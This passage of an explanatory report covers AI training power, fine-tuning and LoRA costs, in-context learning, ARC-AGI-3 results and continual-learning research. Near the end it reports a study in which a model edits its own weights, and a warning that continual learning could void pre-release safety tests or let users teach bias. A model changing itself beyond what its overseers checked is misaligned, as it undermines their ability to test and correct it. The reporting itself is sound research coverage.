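More efficient chips relax this limit because they do more arithmetic with the same power. The power needed for frontier training has only doubled each year, while training compute has grown about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the difference to three changes over ten years: hardware became 12 times more efficient, number formats with fewer digits saved a factor of 8, and training runs became 4 times longer. Together, these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor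 of 384, or 1.8-fold a year.

Longer runs were the smallest of the three, but they will stop helping if it is no longer worthwhile to extend them further. On the same figures, power would then have to grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

Infobae reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It assumes that each rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts and that the building adds 50%. On those assumptions, 100,000 GPUs need 0.29 GW, close to the 0.3 GW that Epoch AI found in operation at Abilene in April 2026. If the racks averaged three quarters of their maximum power, as in the Grok 4 calculation, the run used between 470 and 630 GWh, or one and a half to two times as much as Grok 4.

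Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next big training run to use 400,000 GPUs. That would need about 1.2 GW of power, as much as the largest AI data centres now have.

### The largest sites and the projections for 2030

The largest known AI data centre in 2026 is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity equals that of 1.5 million H100 chips. The previous record holder, the New Carlisle site, has less than half that capacity but draws about 1.1 GW of electricity, so a site's electrical power is only a loose guide to how much computing it can do. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

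Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a company that wants to train a model in one in 2028 has to start building in 2026. Smaller ones can take much less time. xAI brought a 140-megawatt site into operation in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

Projections for 2030 that extend these trends differ by about a factor of two. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity industry, projected that a leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030 and that all AI in the United States could need more than 50 GW. In 2026, Ostrovsky projected 10 GW for a frontier run and 100 GW for American AI data centres if trends continue. For comparison, all American industry used an average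 of 120 GW in 2025.

The lower projection for an individual run fits the recent evidence better. If GPT-6 Astra needed about 0.3 GW in 2026 and power requirements keep doubling annually, a run in 2030 would need about 5 GW. Requirements would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to reach 10 GW by then.

A 10 GW training run would need more power than any American plant can supply, since the largest has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could combine several plants or divide the run between sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

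Whether the grid can keep up is less certain. Ostrovsky thinks it probably can, because energy is cheap relative to chips and developers will pay for new supply. American generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so the lack of growth doesn't show that growth is impossible. The existing grid could also supply another 76 GW if data centres reduced their yearly consumption by 0.25%, cutting back when everyone else needs electricity most. This would be difficult for training runs, which need high power continuously.

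AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, similar to the peak demand of New York State. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency expected all data centres, including those not used for AI, to use around 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 total.

### Training compared with everyday use

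Developers rarely publish how their electricity use divides between training and inference, but their spending on computing is a reasonable substitute, since training and inference run on similar chips. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures leave out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

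Inference doesn't always become the main computing cost as a company grows. At Anthropic, serving customers took at most 44% of computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to meet demand, which limited how much it could spend on serving customers.

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would cover about 500 billion such messages, or one a day from a billion people for 17 months. Agents that work through long tasks use far more energy, so the total energy for running their models can reach the training total much sooner.

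## Must a large model be retrained for every new task?

A company that wanted to filter spam, translate menus and recognise faces once had to collect three datasets and train three networks from scratch. Jeff Dean complained about this in his 2021 essay for Google, though he noted briefly that engineers sometimes specialised a general model for a particular task. Engineers now normally do this with large models.

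A large model doesn't have to be retrained for every new task. A network built for a single task does need its own training, but it can be small and quick to train. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters that learned only from the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's benchmarks. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one H100, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. A version that took 17 minutes solved 44%. Training runs that last for months produce much larger models, which developers adapt to new tasks instead of repeating the run. The methods of adapting them differ enormously in how much computation they need.

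### Fine-tuning the whole model

In full fine-tuning, a developer continues training on examples of the new task and lets every parameter change. The rule C = 6ND still applies, so for a given model the computation is proportional to the number of tokens. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. One pass through ten million tokens, roughly the length of 75 long books, takes 1/1,560,000 of the original computation, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed Meta achieved in pre-training, that is 17 chip-hours, or $34 at $2 per chip-hour.

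Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Holding this model's parameters takes at least 11 H100s. Fine-tuning must also store a gradient for every parameter and the optimizer's running averages, often at higher precision than the parameters. As a result, it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines. On 128 chips, fine-tuning on the ten million tokens would take about eight minutes, plus the time to load everything.

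Real projects cost more, since developers make several passes through the data and try different settings. But a hundred such runs would cost only $3,400, probably less than paying people to write the examples. Storage is a more awkward problem, because every task leaves the developer with another 810-gigabyte copy of the model. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had.

### Low-rank adaptation

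Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the memory and storage. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each matrix. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling number. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it takes only r(d + k) numbers to specify. The developer chooses r, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78%. In return, it can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

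LoRA reduces the amount of computation much less. Full fine-tuning does three calculations at each matrix, and LoRA skips only the one that finds the gradients of W itself, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many FLOP.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter (the A and B matrices for the whole model) has about 44 million numbers and takes up 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. A server can hold one copy of the model and many adapters, and answer requests for different tasks at the same time. Dean had complained of thousands of models for thousands of tasks, but a thousand of these adapters would take up only about as much space as five or six copies of the model.

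Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example and ended at the same loss. It did worse than full fine-tuning when a dataset contained more information than the adapter could store, and in some tests large batches also hurt LoRA more. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the other layers, which hold most of the parameters.

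In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Schulman's explanation is that an attempt with a single score at the end provides only about one bit of information, however long the attempt is. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

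Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found much the same on a practical task, writing up clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to lag.

Other researchers are less convinced that the two methods are equivalent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods leave the model's matrices with very different structures, so two models with the same score on the new task may still behave differently on other tasks. *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) presents a modified LoRA that narrows the performance gap with full fine-tuning, although Schulman's account implies that there should be almost no gap in ordinary use. The choice of learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. In Schulman's experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times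 the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that used the same rate for both would make LoRA look worse than it is.

### Putting the task in the prompt

A user can often skip training and describe the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a company with its own codes for sorting complaints could write a prompt containing twenty complaints, each followed by its code, and then a new complaint without one. As the model processes the new complaint, its attention layers compare it with the earlier text and bring in information from the examples that resemble it. This changes the numbers that represent the current position, and therefore the probabilities for the next token. This all happens in the forward pass, without calculating a loss or gradient, so the model's parameters don't change.

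Large models learn during pre-training to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Web pages and books contain many lists, tables and exercises in which one item follows the pattern of the last, and a model that can work out the pattern predicts the next token better.

GPT-3 made the method famous in 2020. Brown and colleagues tested it on dozens of tasks without fine-tuning, usually with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as its 2,048-token input limit allowed. On three-digit addition, it was right 34% of the time with no examples and 80% with them. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems, so it had not simply memorised the sums. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned model scored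 89.0. In 2020, prompting saved the computation needed for fine-tuning but often gave worse results.

Reading a token takes about 2N operations, a third of what training on it takes (and somewhat more for very long inputs, because of attention). For Llama 3.1 405B, at the speed Meta achieved in pre-training, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Computation (FLOP) | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
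| Pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 million hours |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17 hours |
| LoRA on 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds |

A model that learns a task from examples in its prompt has to read them again for every request. After three requests with the same examples, it has done as much computation as one pass of fine-tuning on them would have taken. Providers avoid this repetition by caching, or storing the intermediate results for text that many requests share. Google charges an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Argon and takes 95% off for cached input, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). At those rates, a 100,000-token manual costs 20 cents the first time and one cent each time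 it is read from the cache.

Input length is the other constraint. Most of the leading models listed in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) accept about a million tokens, some 500 times as many as GPT-3 but only a tenth of the fine-tuning dataset in the table. They also make mistakes on long inputs. On the GraphWalks long-input test, with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%. Google made these measurements itself, according to ASCII's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. A model also keeps nothing from the input afterwards, apart from any notes that other software saves for it.

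### Retrieval and tools

Retrieval helps when the material is too long for the prompt. Suppose a company's manuals total 100 million tokens. Software cuts them into short passages and uses a small network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. Ten passages of 500 tokens add only 5,000 tokens. If a manual changes, the company can replace the affected passages without training anything.

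This works best when the model lacks a fact or a procedure. It helps less with a missing skill, just as a person who looks up the rules of chess still plays badly.

Tools can make up for some of the skills a model lacks. The model writes a command, such as a sum for a calculator or a short program, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got only about 9% of five-digit additions right. A model that can call a calculator doesn't need to be good at addition, but it must recognise when to use the tool and what input to give it, and it may need training for that.

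### Games without instructions

None of this rules out that adaptation works only for tasks close to the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's benchmarks, introduced a test of tasks that a model has not met in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. The games involve no language and need no outside knowledge beyond basic notions such as what an object is. A player scores well by finishing the levels in few actions.

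ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that every person solved every game. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the same figure meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

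When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as the news site The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title. By July, the record was 30.2%, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and in September GPT-6 Astra more than doubled it. These scores are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

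| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | All frontier models | below 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all developers' models under the same conditions. In this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

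Bigio and Sanders had already shown how much a model's score can depend on keeping its earlier reasoning. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

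Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress because the scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

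The choice of harness matters less for the question of retraining, because Astra's parameters stayed fixed with both harnesses and it learned each game from its input. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need much more exploration than people. In a separate set-up where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for a maze game with guards, first a route-finding program and later programs for combat and for predicting patrols.

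ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much intellectual work has none of these features. Still, by September it was clear, as it had not been in March, that a large model could work out an unfamiliar game without retraining.

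### When the ability is missing

The best remaining argument for the complaint is that prompting and light fine-tuning only draw out abilities the model gained in earlier training. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or merely recognised tasks it had learned in pre-training. Some of its failures suggest the latter. When given examples, it recovered 67% of words that had random punctuation inserted between their letters, but less than 1% of words spelled backwards, for which the examples barely helped.

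Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. As Thinking Machines points out, a model that never earns a reward at the start learns nothing, because every attempt gets the same score and training has no better attempts to favor. If a model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts and makes 32 attempts per problem, it would fail every attempt on about 99.997% of problems. Developers can supply worked solutions first or give credit for partial progress, but then they have to know what the missing ability involves.

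The ARC-AGI-3 results also partly support the complaint. OpenAI got from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Astra's score by training new models, not by writing better prompts. Anthropic has not explained the jump by Claude Opus 5, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. It also reports that on a private test the model's gains were narrower and its results were weaker on unfamiliar combinations of rules. If developers trained their models on similar games, a high score shows that a model can learn a new game of a familiar kind, but not that it can learn any new task.

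Some models still lack this ability. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three models with scores above 97% in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 with 100%. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released the same month, scored 96.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences between harnesses may explain some of this, but hardly all of it. Putting a new game into the prompt doesn't help a model much if it hasn't learned how to explore one.

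People also learn by building on what they can already do. In Dean's jump-rope example, the learner can already balance and leap. So a model's reliance on earlier training is not an objection in itself. Critics would have to show that models often lack the abilities a new task requires, and that only full retraining can supply them.

The first half of that claim is hard to test, because nobody has a list of all the tasks people might want done. OpenAI cites one encouraging case, a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, and the training data presumably included plenty about the original.

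A large model usually doesn't have to be retrained from scratch for a new task. Developers can continue pre-training an existing model on material that teaches the missing ability, as the makers of Composer 2 did with code. For Llama 3.1 405B, another 100 billion tokens would take 1/156 of the original computation, or about $340,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is too expensive for every small task, but far less than the $54 million the original training would cost at the same rate.

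Continued training needs suitable material, however, and for some work there is almost none. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a forum post, gives the examples of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps nearly all sessions unrecorded, and private negotiations. A model would have to do such work by generalising from other material or from a few examples in its prompt. The post is very pessimistic about this, partly because no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. That argument is much weaker now, since by July 2026 OpenAI was crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open mathematical problem. But mathematicians publish their proofs, and a computer can check many of them. Therapy offers neither published examples nor automatic checking, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a model could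 learn a therapist's work.

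## Can a model in use keep learning without a full retraining?

A therapist who has worked with a client for a year has learned a great deal that is not in any textbook. A model doing the same job would start every session with the parameters it had at release. Its developer could keep training it on the sessions, and the fine-tuning figures show that this would take little computation. But training on new material tends to damage what a model has already learned, so someone has to check for damage after every update.

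### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Take a network with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, which multiplies its two inputs by them and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 1, so the network correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Its developer now wants it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. Training therefore changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network is now right for (1, 0), but for (1, 1) it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

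The network could give both answers, 3 and 2, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on the new example alone can't find those values, because the loss doesn't include the old example. If the developer trains on both together, the error on the old example pushes w₂ down to −1. The usual remedy is to mix old material in with the new, which is often called replay.

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on 100 deliberately false statements, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania. They then asked it about those statements, their implications, and unchanged facts about the same or similar subjects.

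| Training data | Questions on the new facts | Questions on what follows from them | Questions with unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.0% | 54.1% |
| New facts only | 73.1% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| New facts mixed with unchanged ones | 85.0% | 77.0% | 52.1% |

The fall from 54% to 10% may overstate how much the model forgot. The training always favoured a false answer over a true one, so the model may have learned to give false answers in general. When Zheng and colleagues added plausible future events instead, the same model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, fell only from 44.5% to 40.4%. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell more, from 22.8% to 14.0%. Replay, which mixed in an equal number of general training examples, raised the scores to 43.8% and 24.8% but doubled the number of examples.

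### The cost of checking

A developer can't tell what else an update has changed by testing the model only on the new material. Small losses in other abilities are hard to detect. If a model gets about half of a 1,000-question test right, the standard error of its score is 1.6 percentage points, so the test can easily miss a one-point fall. Comparing the old and new models on the same questions helps, but the developer still needs many questions for every ability that matters.

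Testing an updated model can take more computation than the update itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to a 27-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, using 490 problems with eight answers to each and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. That comes to as many as 64 million tokens, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

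Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as warning that safety tests done before a model's release may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterwards. If a model learned from everybody's feedback, malicious users could also teach it to be racist. A developer could keep this from spreading by giving each customer a separate adapter, but then customers would not benefit from what each other's copies had learned, and the developer would have many more models to test.

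### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks it matters enormously that a released model stays the same. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post, and rated them 5 out of 10 at this. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience, but a model stayed at 5 however much he adjusted its instructions.

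Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student got one attempt, and the teacher then sent them away and gave the next student, who had never held a saxophone, written notes on what had gone wrong. Patel thinks no notes would be good enough for this to work.

Patel accepts that models improve within a session. When he rewrites a bad paragraph and shows the model the result, its later suggestions get better. But this improvement is lost when the session ends, and summaries preserve only some of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel has seen it undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032.

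In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI was not close, because people don't have to rehearse every piece of software before they start work.

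This argument is not very strong. A company can profit this year from training a model to use spreadsheets, even if it expects models to learn such skills on their own in three years. Teaching a common skill once is also more efficient than having millions of copies of a model learn it separately, as Patel acknowledges for browsers and other common tools.

Patel's better argument is about skills that only one workplace needs. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a typical deep learning problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that nobody would build one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and another for each of the hundred or so small tasks she does in a day. Even if computation were cheap,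 somebody would have to collect the examples, run the training and check the result, and it would often be quicker to do the task by hand.

### The replies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on his podcast later in 2025, according to Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed, saying in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", though he gave no details as quoted. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

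Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that a special solution is needed. He thinks developers can get something that looks just like human learning if they keep scaling their systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Patel also disagrees with Mowshowitz. In June 2025 he estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, though a loss close to a quarter would still be a major change.

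Long inputs, written notes and frequent new models might well be enough together for many jobs. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, so customers got a better model every couple of months without doing anything. Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying and adjusting. But a game is short, and a new release doesn't include details such as how one laboratory prepares its slides. The laboratory can either give the model that information each time or have it trained into the parameters.

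### Notes and long inputs

Notes can hold more than Patel's saxophone example suggests. If an employer wrote 1,000 words of feedback every working day, a model that accepts a million tokens could read about three years of it at once. This would cost 10 cents per request at Google's price for cached input to Gemini 4 Argon. Notes also avoid catastrophic forgetting because the parameters don't change, and the employer can read, correct and delete the notes.

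Even the best models make mistakes on inputs this long, and a model given a fact may still fail to infer what follows from it. When Zheng and colleagues put facts about invented events into the prompts of small models, the models answered 91% of direct questions correctly but only 33% of questions about the events' consequences. The study did not include frontier models, which would probably do much better.

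Notes also work badly for anything that is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of timing. The look of a macrophage may be another example, although a multimodal model could also keep pictures in its notes. Patel thinks summaries suit software engineering better than most work because so much of it is already text.

### Models that write their own training data

It is hard to teach a model the contents of a document by training on it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on encyclopedia passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Training on a single passage raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%, although the model could understand the passages well when they were in its prompt. Training probably taught it to continue that text, which doesn't help much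 when the same fact is worded differently in a question.

Their method, SEAL, has the model rewrite the passage first:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A LoRA adapter trains on those statements.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The lists that led to the best scores become training examples, so the model gets better at writing useful lists.

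Accuracy rose to 39.7% with the model's own lists before step 4, and to 47.0% after two rounds of step 4. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model trained on 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8% with SEAL's lists and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's. So a small model can learn to prepare its own study material, but it still got more than half the questions wrong, and it could have been given the passages to read instead.

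SEAL is slow to train because each list needs its own fine-tuning run and test, which together take 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 of these runs and tests, or four to six hours if they are done one at a time. The method also needs questions with known answers, which new documents don't usually include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the document is still in its input.

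"Self-Adapting Language Models" also tests SEAL on a series of updates. As the model took in new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this forgetting, which matters because a model that worked for months would need a great many updates.

### Parameters that change at different speeds

The brain seems to avoid catastrophic forgetting by splitting learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, and the neocortex changes slowly. An ordinary language model discards what attention extracts from the input afterwards, and the large layers that hold the results of training stay frozen.

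Google Research has tried to fill the gap between these extremes. Its Titans design, from December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a frozen model and updates it whenever something surprising turns up in the input. In November 2025 the company followed this with Nested Learning, which replaces the single frozen layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give the rule. A block with interval C stays fixed for C steps and then changes by

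new parameters = old parameters − sum of the last C gradients, each times its learning rate

If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the fast block changes ten times for each change in the slow one. The fast block can adapt to the current topic, while the slow one responds to a much longer stretch of text, over which short-lived influences should partly cancel out.

Hope, the first model with this design, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. It did better than standard models on several benchmarks, but when an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether this was enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and that the method probably just made the model forget a little less. The slower blocks also have limited room, so whatever a fast block passes on may overwrite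 what a slower one already holds.

Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method deals with this by adding room. The model periodically stops taking input, and before a fast block changes, the method copies what it has learned into the next slower block:

1. Calculate the fast block's update, but do not apply it yet.
2. Switch on a small set of unused parameters in the slower block, similar to a LoRA adapter.
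3. Train only these new parameters, so that the model gives the same outputs with the update as it gave without it.
4. Apply the update, and clear any temporary parameters from the fast block so that it can use them again.

The copying doesn't change the old parameters in the slower block. In a further stage, which the paper calls dreaming, the model generates practice text, keeps the samples that seem most useful and trains on them. This stage builds on SEAL.

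In the most relevant test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. When a standard model was given material on the two languages in turn in its input, it translated much worse than when it learned only one. A version of Hope with three stages of copying kept nearly all of its ability. On questions about single passages, the full method scored 48.9% and SEAL scored 46.7%. Without the dreaming stage, which was borrowed from SEAL, the method scored 35.7%, so most of the gain on that test came from that stage.

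The sleep method's other lead over SEAL, on a set of abstract puzzles, may amount to only three more successes. The sleep method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but SEAL's test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each. If the sleep method also had 40 attempts, it succeeded in 32 and SEAL in 29.

Google presented the method in a blog post on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal notes that this is research and not a product, that Google has not reported how much computing a sleep cycle takes, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The missing figure matters because developers would have little reason to use a sleep cycle that took as much computing as a training run. The supply of spare parameters is also finite, because in practice they are built into the model from the beginning and switched on later. Removing a false fact from the lasting parameters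 without damaging anything else is still an unsolved problem.

### Training on new events

A developer who only wants to keep a model up to date can use a simpler approach and train it on a lot of newly written text about recent events. How well this works is hard to test with real news, which soon gets into the training data of newer models. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, ParallelEvents, from 41 invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a World Cup in 2034 and a typhoon in Japan. Reviewers made sure the details were consistent with each other.

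The Synapse training method uses GPT-4.1 to write news articles about each event, then questions with good and bad answers. The bad answers include outdated facts, made-up facts and refusals to answer something the model should now know. Some of the questions are ones nobody could answer, and the good response to those is to decline.

GPT-4.1 wrote 210 articles, totaling about 235,000 words, on 542 facts about 29 events. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once takes 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 38 seconds on one H100 at 40% utilization. The 28,000 question pairs and a similar number of general examples add to this, but the total is still trivial next to pre-training.

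| Model | Best prompting methods | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Nearly all of Synapse's advantage was on harder questions, particularly those about consequences, such as how a typhoon would affect the local economy. This was partly because the prompted models declined to answer 44% of those questions, while Synapse trains models not to decline unnecessarily. Prompting was better on direct questions. About 64% of the cases where prompting beat Synapse involved numbers, such as the typhoon's exact wind speed. Giving the Synapse models ten looked-up facts with each question removed this weakness. It therefore seems sensible to train models on what an event means and look up the figures.

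ParallelEvents is still an easy version of the problem. The models took in all the facts at once, and the largest test had only 1,536 facts, a tiny fraction of a year's news. Zheng and colleagues also removed the contradictions that real reports contain. As Inc. Russia points out, nobody has yet tested Synapse as a system for continuous updating on real events.

### Editing the weights directly

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported a way of changing a model's weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a programming environment with gradients and optimizers switched off. In each session, the model could write code to change its weights and run the changed version up to 20 times to check for improvement. In the main experiment, the software then tested the edit once on reserved problems,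 and the model submitted or withdrew it.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Each session began with the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last, so the gains did not accumulate. The paper claims that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but if the two best edits had come in the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen after the second.

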